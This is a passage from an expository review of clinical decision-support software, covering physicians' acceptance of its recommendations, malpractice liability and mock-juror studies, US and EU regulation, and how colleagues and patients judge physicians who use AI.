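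Physicians also had reason to question the purpose of the pathways, because Kaiser Permanente listed cost to the organisation alongside efficacy and toxicity in a presentation of its requirements. Ichiuji and colleagues explain that the people who wrote the pathways considered evidence, efficacy and safety first, and patients' preferences and cost afterwards. An oncologist who trusts colleagues to keep to that order can accept a preferred treatment more easily than one who suspects that an administrator chose the cheapest.

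### Anaemia treatment in a dialysis unit

Physicians do not accept all of a system's advice, even when they like the system and its recommendations appear automatically. Yang, Cheng and Kuo (2025), in *Qualitative study on physicians' acceptance of a clinical decision support system*, studied a program at a large hospital in Taiwan that recommends doses of iron and of drugs that stimulate red blood cell production for hemodialysis patients. The program uses rules based on changes in each patient's blood tests over the previous two weeks, and the physician doesn't have to enter anything.

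Yang interviewed the hospital's 17 other kidney specialists and trainees three years after the program arrived. All 17 found it helpful and easy to use, and 14 said it saved time, but they estimated that they adopted 50% to 90% of its recommendations. An earlier analysis at the hospital found that 78.6% of prescriptions matched the recommendations.

When Yang asked the physicians what would make them accept more recommendations, all 17 prioritized solid evidence that the program worked, such as more stable blood counts. Recognition by peers and instructions from superiors also influenced them. Fourteen said their supervisors already favoured the program, and 15 said the hospital did. Their remaining doubts were mainly about the advice. Ten said the program considered too few facts about the patient, ten said it could not handle unforeseen situations, and seven said two weeks of results were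 not enough.

Yang and colleagues argue that theories of technology acceptance should give more weight to professional autonomy. Their interviews only partly support this. The physicians did not feel that the program threatened their autonomy, because they could reject its advice. But 12 of the 17 opposed letting it issue prescriptions directly, however strong the evidence. They were objecting to a possible future rule, which cannot explain why they overrode recommendations from a program that was already optional. Doubts about particular doses explain the overrides better. The physicians may also have been reluctant to criticise the program, since their interviewer was a senior colleague who was studying it.

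In the dialysis unit, accepting the recommended dose was quicker than working one out, and some physicians admitted that when busy, they adopted a reasonable-looking dose without reviewing the patient's data again. In the community clinics, by contrast, the list took time to open and discuss, so physicians used it less in short visits. Time pressure can therefore raise acceptance as well as lower use, and a physician who accepts a dose to save time is less likely to notice when it is wrong.

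## Liability for following or rejecting a recommendation

A physician who adopts a plausible dose without checking it, as some did in the Taiwanese dialysis unit, may have to defend that choice if the dose harms the patient. A physician who overrides a recommendation that turns out to have been right may have to do the same. In both cases, the patient would usually sue for negligence, and courts decide such claims mainly by asking what other competent physicians would have done. This standard tends to protect physicians who give customary treatment, even when a system ranks a better treatment first. Mock jurors, however, give the system's advice more weight than it has in traditional legal analysis.

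### What a patient has to prove

In the United States, a patient who sues a physician for negligence must show that each of four things is more likely than not:

1. Duty: the physician was responsible for the patient's care. Once treatment has begun, the parties seldom dispute this.
2. Breach: the physician fell below the standard of care, which is the conduct expected of a reasonably competent physician in the circumstances. Expert witnesses, usually from the same specialty, tell the court what that standard was.
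3. Causation: the patient would have avoided the injury if the physician had met the standard.
4. Harm: the patient suffered an actual injury.

A patient can lose a claim against a plainly careless physician if the carelessness probably didn't cause the harm. If a physician wrongly fails to prescribe a drug that prevents a fraction r of strokes, and the patient has a stroke, the chance that the drug would have prevented it is roughly r. Warfarin prevents about two-thirds of strokes in atrial fibrillation, so a patient who should have received it can probably prove causation. In the invented example of the man with an 18.5% risk, treating his blood pressure would lower that risk by only about a quarter. If his physician ignored that recommendation and he had a heart attack, the treatment would probably not have prevented it. He would lose under the ordinary rule, though some American states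 compensate patients for a lost chance of avoiding harm.

A claim can also fail on both breach and causation. Suppose a child in the Vanderbilt trial developed a clot after the team declined to give heparin. Parents who sued would have to show that competent teams would have given the drug and that it would probably have prevented the clot. Without good evidence that heparin protects such children, the parents would struggle to show either, even if the model had predicted the risk accurately.

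### Eight possible cases

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the American law professors Price, Gerke and Cohen set out how these rules apply to AI advice. They distinguished eight cases by whether the advice was for standard or unusual care, whether it was right, and whether the physician followed it.

In the version below, drug A is the customary treatment and few physicians use drug B. Only one of the two would harm this patient. The system is right if it ranks the harmless drug first.

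| Case | Ranked first | Was the system right? | Physician's response | Drug given | Result | Is the physician likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (customary) | Yes | Follows | A | Good | No |
| 2 | A (customary) | Yes | Rejects | B | Harm | Yes |
| 3 | A (customary) | No | Follows | A | Harm | No |
| 4 | A (customary) | No | Rejects | B | Good | No |
| 5 | B (unusual) | Yes | Follows | B | Good | No |
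| 6 | B (unusual) | Yes | Rejects | A | Harm | No |
| 7 | B (unusual) | No | Follows | B | Harm | Yes |
| 8 | B (unusual) | No | Rejects | A | Good | No |

Suppose a woman has a lung infection and the system ranks drug B first. If her physician prescribes B and she recovers (case 5), she has no injury to sue over. If B damages her liver (case 7), her expert can testify that few competent physicians would have prescribed it, and the physician cannot escape liability merely because the software recommended it. If the physician instead prescribes A and she gets worse (case 6), an expert for the defence can truthfully say that most colleagues would have done the same.

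The physician is exposed to liability only in cases 2 and 7, where the unusual drug does harm. The system recommended against that drug in case 2 and recommended it in case 7, so on this analysis its advice does not affect liability.

This can set a physician's legal interest against the patient's health. The risk of liability is:

chance of liability = chance of harm × chance of liability if harm occurs

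Suppose drug A, the customary treatment, harms 10 patients in 100, and drug B, an unusual choice, harms 6. Suppose also, using invented win rates, that a harmed patient wins a claim one time in 50 after A and one time in five after B. Treating 100 patients would then lead to an average of 0.2 successful claims with A and 1.2 with B. A physician who prescribes B would prevent four injuries but face six times as many successful claims. B would carry the lower legal risk only if a patient harmed by it were less than 1.67 times as likely to win as a patient harmed by A.

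Price and colleagues warned that physicians may therefore use AI only to confirm decisions, according to MedTech Dive's report on their article. A ranked list would then help physicians least in the cases where it could improve on customary practice.

The choice is often less stark than in the table. A guideline may permit four drugs for high blood pressure, and a physician who prescribes the third on a ranked list is still giving standard care. Most American courts also accept a treatment that a respectable minority of physicians would use, which can protect both physicians who adopt a new treatment early and those who keep using an old one. Physicians face the greatest risk of liability when they use treatments with hardly any professional support.

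The standard can also change. If most specialists in a field came to rely on a system, a physician who followed its unusual advice in case 7 could argue that competent colleagues would have done the same. A physician who rejected good advice in case 6 might become liable, but probably only later, because the respectable-minority rule would protect the older treatment for some time.

### How mock jurors judge treatment decisions

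American juries decide many of the malpractice cases that reach trial, so jurors' views of what a reasonable physician would do matter for liability. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, studied these views in a sample of US adults in March 2020. Each participant read about a physician treating a patient with ovarian cancer at a hospital that routinely used an approved system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard 900 mg or an unusual 4,500 mg, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

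In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide whether a colleague met the standard of care. The table gives average ratings, and a higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

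| Dose given | Dose the system recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Standard | Unusual | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, participants acting as jurors rated a physician 1.22 points higher if the system had recommended the dose the physician gave, whether that dose was standard or unusual. They rated a physician 0.68 points higher for giving the standard dose, whether the physician had followed or rejected the system's advice. They therefore gave the advice almost twice as much weight as medical custom.

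Participants' ratings departed most from the traditional legal analysis when the advice was unusual. Under that analysis, a physician who rejects unusual advice and gives standard care should be safer from liability than one who follows it. Participants in 2020 instead rated the physician who followed it slightly more reasonable (5.09 against 4.55), and none of the three later samples showed a clear difference. If real juries reacted this way, a physician would have little legal reason to reject a recommendation just because it was unusual.

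The effect of the system's advice was much smaller among Americans in 2023, at 0.42 points. German physicians rated a colleague lower for rejecting standard advice and giving the unusual dose, but not significantly lower for rejecting unusual advice and giving the standard dose. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that all three groups considered both the system's advice and medical custom, but the evidence is weaker for the physicians because the sample was small and the test for an effect of custom was not significant (p = 0.23).

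Tobia and colleagues excluded 704 of the 2,060 people who finished their survey, mostly for failing comprehension questions. The remaining groups ranged from 284 to 401 people, so the exclusions may have affected some scenarios more than others. But the results showed the same pattern when everyone was included.

A larger problem is that participants heard no expert witnesses. In a real trial, an oncologist's explanation of why five times the usual dose was dangerous might change many jurors' minds. Judges also dismiss some claims before a jury hears them, and most of the others settle. The experiments are good evidence that ordinary people don't automatically blame a physician for trusting software, but they cannot show how often such a physician would lose in court.

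### Radiologists who missed what AI had found

Jurors may be harsher when the physician overlooks a problem that the software detected. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested this in a June 2025 study in *NEJM AI*. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed, which left the patient with permanent brain damage, or a lung cancer, which killed the patient.

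Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that when AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist had rejected its finding, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Fewer sided with the patient when AI had also missed the problem. Bernstein warned that missing something AI has found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

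Participants were less likely to blame the radiologist if they learned the AI's error rate. Suppose a program flags 10 scans in 100 for a possible bleed, and only one of those 10 patients has one. A radiologist who dismissed all 10 warnings would be right nine times, but only the patient with the bleed would have a reason to sue. Jurors who never hear about the false alarms may think the radiologist ignored a dependable warning. AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, quotes a similar explanation, that people may expect more of AI than it can deliver.

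Blame can also depend on how many times a radiologist looks at a scan. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed an abnormality after looking at the scan either once or twice. About 75% thought the radiologist who looked once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who looked twice. The second look made no difference to the patient, so participants apparently gave credit for the effort. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* presents the second look as a way to lower liability, but requiring two looks at every scan uses up some of the time that AI was meant to save.

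These results apply only partly to treatment. By the time of a trial, everyone knows whether a scan showed a bleed, but when a patient does badly on the second-ranked drug, nobody can know whether the first would have worked. A jury could still assume it would have, because the harm to the patient makes the rejected recommendation look right. The physician's lawyers would then need to explain how often the top-ranked treatment fails.

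### Whether a stored recommendation can be used against a physician

Electronic records can store a recommendation, the time someone opened it, and any reason the physician gave for overriding it. In an American lawsuit, the patient's lawyers can usually obtain these records. Griffin (2021) observed in *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Health Care* that electronic records with AI features already had a growing role in malpractice cases.

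A stored recommendation can become evidence against a physician who overrode it, but it doesn't establish the standard of care. Courts commonly treat clinical guidelines as evidence of good practice without making them binding, and software advice would probably have no higher status. The patient would normally need an expert to testify that a competent physician would have followed the recommendation. The record can prove that the physician had the advice, which makes it harder to argue that nobody had thought of the other treatment.

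The same record can help the defence. A note such as "refused statin, muscle pain on two previous drugs" gives a reason that others can check, and the computer records when the physician wrote it. An explanation that first appears after the patient's injury is less convincing.

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license American physicians, gave similar advice in its 2024 statement *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. The statement holds physicians responsible for how they respond to AI recommendations. A physician who departs from a recommendation should document the reason, and one who follows it should also be able to justify the treatment. The statement is guidance for state boards, which can discipline a physician even if no patient sues.

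If a system requires a written reason for each override but none for acceptance, however, a hurried physician may accept a doubtful recommendation to avoid the typing. A hospital could reduce this pressure by asking for reasons only when the recommendation is strong and the physician's choice differs greatly from it.

Liability could also arise when nobody opens the list. In the community clinics that had CV Wizard, staff left the list unused at about four-fifths of eligible visits. A patient who later had a heart attack could show that the advice had been available with one click. But the standard of care depends largely on what other physicians do, so it is hard to prove that ignoring a list was negligent when most clinics ignore them, and it would be easier if their use became widespread.

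### What courts have decided

Court decisions give physicians little guidance so far. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 American court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software, some of them outside medicine. The medical cases fell into three groups: faults in software that manages care, harm after physicians consulted software about a patient, and malfunctions of software inside devices. In November 2026, Bettelheim reported that experts still saw few established precedents.

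The most closely related court decision is the Alabama Supreme Court's 2023 ruling in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*. Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to a clinic for heart tests because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic sent his test measurements to HeartWise, whose software marked each result as normal or abnormal. It marked his heart ultrasound as normal. One of the clinic's physicians later testified that nobody had interpreted the actual ultrasound images before Sampson died. A nurse practitioner told him in effect that his heart was healthy, and about two weeks later he collapsed and died of an inherited heart condition.

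His widow sued the clinic, its two physicians and HeartWise. A trial judge ruled for all of them without a trial, and she appealed. The supreme court's decision was mixed:

- Her negligence claim against HeartWise failed.
- Her fraud claim against HeartWise could continue, because she had substantial evidence that her husband had relied on the company's descriptions of its program.
- Her negligence claims against the clinic and physicians could continue, because they had never asked the trial judge to dismiss those claims.

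Commentators sometimes overstate what the court decided. Mello and Guha say the case could go to trial on the allegation that the physicians should have scrutinised the software's output. That was the substance of her complaint, but the court revived it on procedural grounds and did not rule on whether relying on the software was negligent. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* cites the case to show that a software licence can protect a developer by leaving final responsibility with the clinic. The licence helped HeartWise against the negligence claim but did not end the fraud claim.

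Other lawsuits against developers have had mixed results. One court allowed a claim that a confusing screen had led physicians to believe mistakenly that they had scheduled a treatment. In a case outside medicine, a court dismissed a design-defect claim because it did not consider an algorithm a product. Patients also struggle to prove what was wrong with the software, since showing that the output was mistaken is not enough. Mello and Guha expect this to be especially hard with AI, whose workings even specialists may not be able to explain.

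Mello and Guha describe no named decision in which a physician was sued for rejecting a ranked treatment. The fear of such a lawsuit therefore rests mainly on legal reasoning and on the experiments with jurors. New disputes may also arise without a physician's involvement. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports a 2026 suit over advice that a chatbot allegedly gave directly to a patient. With no physician between the software and the patient, OpenAI cannot argue that a physician made the final decision.

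### American rules for decision-support software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, a CDS function is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
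3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the developer does not intend the professional to "rely primarily" on them.

Under guidance the FDA issued in 2022, software could meet the third criterion if it offered a list of treatment options, even a ranked one, but not if it gave only one specific treatment. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics complained that developers had to invent alternatives even where guidelines pointed to one best treatment.

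The FDA revised this policy in January 2026. It now intends not to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA did not change its reading of the statute or explain how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) warns that the FDA can withdraw this leniency from a product or a whole category.

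If a guideline permits four blood-pressure drugs for a patient, software that ranks all four can qualify as a non-device. Software that names only the best one does not clearly fall under the new policy, because the other three are also appropriate. If allergies and kidney disease rule out three of the drugs, software that names only the fourth would fit the policy much better. The policy therefore still favours lists over single recommendations in many ordinary decisions, although physicians in the 2026 sepsis experiment did no better with a list than with a single recommendation.

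The fourth criterion is harder for complex systems to meet. CV Wizard uses a public equation and familiar facts about the patient. AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* gives a similar example from the 2026 guidance: software that predicts future cardiovascular risk from established clinical data can qualify as a non-device, but it would be a device if it predicted an imminent event. The AI Clinician would probably need FDA review because no physician could check its model at the bedside. If a language model's stated reasons did not produce its ranking, a physician who reads them has not reviewed the basis for that ranking.

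Meeting the criteria doesn't protect a physician from a negligence claim. It may make such a claim easier to bring, because a physician who could have checked the basis for a recommendation and didn't has less excuse for following bad advice. FDA review affects developers' liability more than physicians'. Makers of devices that have passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest form of review, can often block claims under state law. Most AI devices have gone through a less demanding process that generally doesn't give their makers this protection, and makers of software outside the device rules don't have it either.

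Hospitals and clinics have a separate duty to prevent discrimination. A 2024 federal rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act covers "patient care decision support tools", which include simple scores and flowcharts as well as AI. By May 2025, health organisations that receive federal funds had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

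The rule doesn't ban those inputs, some of which make a score more accurate or fairer, as sex does in the revised MELD. But under the rule, a physician who doubts that a ranking is fair to a particular group has a reason to tell the hospital, which has a legal duty to investigate. The rule also adds to the risk of following advice without question.

### European rules

European Union law makes it easier for patients to sue the makers of faulty software. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. A patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but need not prove that the maker was careless.

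Several provisions address problems that American patients have faced. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the patient has made a plausible case. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely, although the company can rebut the presumption. A company cannot exclude its liability to an injured patient by contract, even with a licence like HeartWise's. A physician's mistake that also contributed to the harm does not reduce what the company owes the patient.

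One bad result would not prove that a ranking was defective. If a system correctly estimates that a drug helps 80% of similar patients, the other 20% will still not benefit. A patient would have a stronger case if the program had failed to account for a recorded allergy or mixed up two units of measurement. The directive also leaves physicians' liability to national law, which is generally based on fault. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims, but the European Commission abandoned it in 2025.

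The EU's AI Act aims to prevent harm and treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or part of one, that needs an independent assessment before sale. Most software that recommends treatments for individual patients probably qualifies. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to over-reliance, and disregard or override the output. Hospitals must assign oversight to competent, trained staff, monitor the system, and keep any logs they control for at least six months.

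These duties support a physician's freedom to reject a recommendation, but the logs could also show that a physician rejected good advice or accepted bad advice within seconds. The requirements for medical devices were due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed giving companies until August 2028.

### Proposals to move liability away from physicians

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of American physicians, wants developers and hospitals to carry more of the risk. In October 2026 it published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health organisations. The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, the contract terms that settle who pays when a patient sues (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

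*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in November the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians who use an AI product as intended when the product injures a patient. Claims would go to the maker or vendor instead. Hospitals, insurers and others that require physicians to use a particular product would be responsible for harm from its errors. AI companies would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

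The case for shifting liability away from the physician is strongest when the physician could not have found the error. The AMA gives the example of a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, which the physician may be unable to verify. The developer can test the software on thousands of patients, while the physician sees one recommendation at a time. Physicians also can't avoid the risk by declining to use the system if their hospital requires it.

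Broad legal protection for physicians who follow the software could make them less likely to reject poor recommendations. In the experiments, physicians often rejected such recommendations and chose something better, and the threat of liability gives them one reason to keep doing so. If only following the software guaranteed protection, a physician who doubted a recommendation would be legally safer accepting it. A narrower law could protect physicians from liability only for errors that a reasonable check would not have revealed, although courts would then have to decide what counts as a reasonable check.

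A law that protected physicians from liability could also harm patients. If courts continued to treat software as a service, or to demand proof of a specific design fault, an injured patient might have nobody to sue successfully. Such a law would therefore need to be paired with a workable claim against the software's maker. The new European directive creates such a claim but does not protect the physician.

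Other groups accept only parts of the AMA's plan. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how systems perform, because hospitals have trouble finding flaws in opaque software. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Developers who faced more liability might restrict their systems to customary treatments, which would bring back the problem that Price and colleagues identified.

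Hospitals might refuse systems that would help patients. Suppose physicians, hospitals and makers share the cost of 90 injuries equally, so that hospitals pay for 30. A new system cuts the injuries to 60, but a new law makes hospitals pay for two-thirds of them, or 40, even though 30 fewer patients were harmed. Under that law, hospitals would save money only if the system reduced injuries below 45.

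Contracts can divide the cost of liability without a new law. Mello and Guha suggest that developers pay for errors in a model's output and hospitals pay for poor installation or misuse. They think hospitals can get these terms because many developers are competing for their business. A small clinic has less bargaining power, and the physicians who must use the system may not take part in the negotiations.

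## How colleagues and patients judge physicians who use such systems

Colleagues and patients can think less of a physician for consulting software even when the treatment works, whereas a patient can sue only after an injury. Reducing the legal risk can also increase the risk to the physician's reputation. For example, a note explaining why a physician overrode a recommendation may help in court, but every colleague who reads it learns that the physician consulted software. Most research on this loss of reputation asks people to rate a physician in a written case.

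### Ratings by other clinicians

In August and September 2024, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) surveyed 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins for *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*. They included 178 physicians, and most of the others were trainees, nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Each read one of three randomly assigned versions of a case in which a physician recommends a new blood-sugar drug for a patient with diabetes. One version did not mention AI. In another, the physician used generative AI, such as a language model, as the main decision-making tool, and in the third, only to verify the decision. The recommendation was the same in all three.

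| Physician's use of AI | Clinical skill (1–7) | Competence (1–7) | Quality of the healthcare experience (1–5 stars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 5.93 | 5.99 | 4.48 |
| To verify the decision | 4.99 | 4.94 | 3.72 |
| As the main decision-making tool | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.08 |

All the differences were statistically significant. Presenting the AI as a check removed only about half of the penalty.

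The skill rating averaged two answers, one about how well the physician managed the case and one about whether the new drug was appropriate. The answers were closely correlated, so participants probably also thought less of the prescription, even though it was the same in every version.

Part of the penalty may be reasonable, because colleagues see less evidence of a physician's own skill when the physician relies mainly on AI, and over-reliance is a danger. These concerns are weaker when the physician decides first and then checks the decision with AI, but participants still rated such a physician about one point lower for both skill and competence.

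Participants may also have doubted the software. On a seven-point scale, their average rating of generative AI's usefulness for accuracy was 4.30, barely above the midpoint. A version customised for Johns Hopkins scored 4.96. Yang, Dai and colleagues nevertheless conclude that clinicians clearly see generative AI as beneficial.

Fewer than 7% of the roughly 4,000 clinicians invited through a mailing list completed the survey, so they may not have been typical. No version of the case had the physician ask a colleague for advice, so the experiment can't show whether participants objected to AI or to a physician needing help.

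### Asking a computer or asking a colleague

Research comparing patients' views of physicians with and without computer aids began with Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2007), who reported four experiments in *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid*. In the first two, students imagined that they might have a broken ankle or a blood clot in the leg. The physician used no computer aid, an unspecified one, or one developed at a prestigious medical centre. The third experiment presented the same three kinds of physician to 74 patients in a clinic's waiting room. In all three, participants rated the unaided physician's diagnostic ability highest, even compared with the physician whose aid came from the prestigious centre.

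The fourth experiment tested 131 medical students in their third or fourth year. Some read about a physician who followed the computer's recommendation, and others about one who rejected it and treated the patient either more or less aggressively than it advised. The students, too, rated a physician who used no aid highest. Physicians who consulted the computer received lower ratings even when they rejected its advice.

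In *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?*, Shaffer, Probst and colleagues (2013) compared an unaided physician with one who used a computer aid and one who consulted an expert colleague. Participants rated the unaided physician significantly higher than the one who used the computer, but not significantly higher than the one who consulted a colleague. This suggests that people objected more to the computer than to asking for help.

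One possible reason, Shaffer told American Medical News (2013), is that a computer may seem to intrude on the relationship between patient and physician because the physician's attention appears to be elsewhere. If so, physicians might avoid some of the penalty by reading the ranked list before entering the room, though the experiments did not test this.

### Whether the penalty has shrunk

Physicians now use AI far more than they did when those studies appeared. An American Medical Association survey, reported in *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, found that 81% used it in their practices in 2026, up from 38% in 2023. If physicians who used AI were judged more harshly only because it was unfamiliar, that penalty should be fading.

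In January 2025, Reis, Reis and Kunde showed 1,276 American adults fictitious advertisements for family doctors (*Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Some advertisements did not mention AI, while others said that the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. On a five-point scale, participants rated the competence of doctors who used AI for treatment at 3.58, compared with 3.85 when AI was not mentioned. Their willingness to make an appointment was 3.15, compared with 3.61. Even mentioning AI for administration lowered willingness to 3.32, so some people apparently disliked any mention of AI, including uses that leave medical decisions to the doctor.

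Members of the public who saw doctors' advertisements rated those who used AI in treatment as slightly less competent, by 0.3 standard deviations, a unit that allows comparison between different rating scales. A rough calculation from the Johns Hopkins figures puts the penalty among clinicians at 0.7 when the doctor used AI as a check and 1.6 when AI was the main tool. Clinicians may therefore judge AI users more harshly than the public does, but the difference could also arise because the advertisements did not say how heavily the doctor relied on AI.

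Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) found that the penalty depends on what the software does and when the physician looks at it. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* reports their two experiments, run in Germany in 2025 with 489 and 570 participants. Each participant imagined being the patient in four eye consultations. The AI either only highlighted features in images of the retina or also suggested a diagnosis, which is closer to recommending a treatment. The second experiment also varied whether the physician assessed the case independently before seeing the AI's output. The table gives its results on seven-point scales.

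| Physician's use of AI | Trust in the medical decision | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| Highlighted features, seen with the images | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| Highlighted features, seen after the physician's own assessment | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| Suggested diagnosis, seen with the images | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| Suggested diagnosis, seen after the physician's own assessment | 5.35 | 5.67 |

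Participants trusted the decision significantly less than one made without AI, but only when the physician saw the suggested diagnosis from the start. This loss of trust disappeared when the physician formed an opinion first. Highlighted features increased trust. In written comments, participants worried that a wrong suggestion could bias the physician, and many wanted AI as an independent second opinion. The worry is well founded, since physicians in the sepsis and antidepressant experiments sometimes followed bad advice.

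Participants' willingness to follow the advice changed less than their trust. However the physician used AI, they were not significantly less willing to follow the advice than when the physician used none. But every case involved a worrying result that needed action, and patients might be less willing to accept AI-assisted advice to do nothing. The participants were also young, with an average age of about 25.

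Judgements of expertise may also depend on who starts the software. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 166 people watch a simulated ultrasound scan for a blood clot. Participants rated the technician's expertise higher when AI monitored every scan automatically than when the technician asked AI for help or worked without it. People may take a request for help as a sign of weakness but see automatic checking as part of a careful procedure. Participants were rating a technician, however, and patients may expect more independent judgement from a physician.

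None of these experiments repeated an earlier one with similar participants, so they can't show how much the penalty has changed since 2007. It still appeared in some settings in 2025 and was absent in others. Evidence from other occupations is mixed on whether it will last. In a hiring experiment described in *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), people who did not use AI themselves were less likely to hire those who did, which suggests that the penalty could fade as more people use AI. But Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) report in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* that reviewers rated engineers' competence 9% lower for identical code if they believed AI had helped write it.

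### Hidden use and lost referrals

Physicians who expect to lose standing for using the software can avoid it or use it without telling anyone. In four experiments with 4,439 participants, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) found that people who used AI at work expected and received lower ratings of their competence and motivation (*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*).

For *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 American physicians about a mock-up of an AI drug-recommendation tool. One would not tell patients about the tool because doing so might advertise that "I'm no better than the computer I sit in front of". No other physician is quoted as wanting to hide it, so the interviews don't establish how common this motive is. All but one of the 19 planned to make their own decision, compare it with guidelines and only then look at the AI's recommendation.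 German participants also trusted this order more, although the physicians explained it mainly as good professional practice.

Other physicians don't mention AI to their patients, but aren't trying to hide it. In *Sociotechnical influences on the adoption and use of AI-enabled clinical decision support systems in ophthalmology*, three eye specialists who had used such systems said their patients didn't know about the software because it ran in the background. Many physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Therapeutic Relationship in Mental Health Care* favoured openness, but wanted to decide for themselves when and how to tell patients.

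Physicians can also consult software that their hospital does not provide. In *Assessment of Non-Institutional AI Tool Usage Among Clinicians*, Pungitore and Mosier (2026) surveyed clinicians and medical students at an academic medical centre in Arizona. Of 44 respondents, 43 had used outside AI tools for work in the previous six months, and 28 had used tools for diagnosis or decision support. Only about 2.2% of those invited responded, and people interested in AI were probably more likely to do so. Pungitore and Mosier did not ask whether respondents hid their use. A hospital usually has no record of what outside software recommended, so it can't tell whether a physician accepted or overrode the advice.

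Hiding the use of a decision-support system also stops colleagues from learning from one another. Office workers interviewed for *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) removed signs of AI from their work to avoid disapproval, which left others less aware of how people were using it. A physician who hides a system's help cannot easily warn colleagues if it recommends the wrong dose for patients with kidney disease. If the system helps, colleagues may credit the physician alone and keep believing that good physicians don't need it.

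A physician with a lower reputation can also lose patients. Yang, Dai and colleagues point out that patients often can't judge a physician's quality and rely on other clinicians to refer them to a specialist. A specialist who receives ten new patients a year from each of 20 colleagues would lose 20 of those 200 patients if two colleagues started referring elsewhere, even if no patient was harmed or complained. The Johns Hopkins researchers didn't test the link between reputation and referrals, because they measured only ratings.

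Using a decision-support system should harm a physician's reputation less where nearly everyone uses the same one. Kaiser Permanente's oncologists place most eligible orders through its treatment pathways, so others can infer little about an individual oncologist's skill from that use. A physician who is the only user in a clinic is much more conspicuous.

### Patients who approve

Some patients think better of a physician who uses AI. In focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, most participants said AI use would not change their opinion of their physician, and many saw it as a sign that the physician was keeping up to date. People may be more tolerant of AI use when asked about it directly than when they rate a physician without knowing what the researchers are comparing.

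Patients may also object when a physician rejects a computer's advice. In *How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids by physicians*, Nurek and Kostopoulou (2023) asked 730 British adults to imagine seeing a doctor about stomach pain and constipation. A program listed possible diagnoses and recommended a test to rule out a serious one. Before learning the diagnosis, participants rated their satisfaction about 14 to 20 points higher out of 100 if the doctor followed the recommendation. The difference was larger if they were worried or the disease turned out to be serious. About 60% thought that doctors should use such programs frequently or always, and 6% said never.

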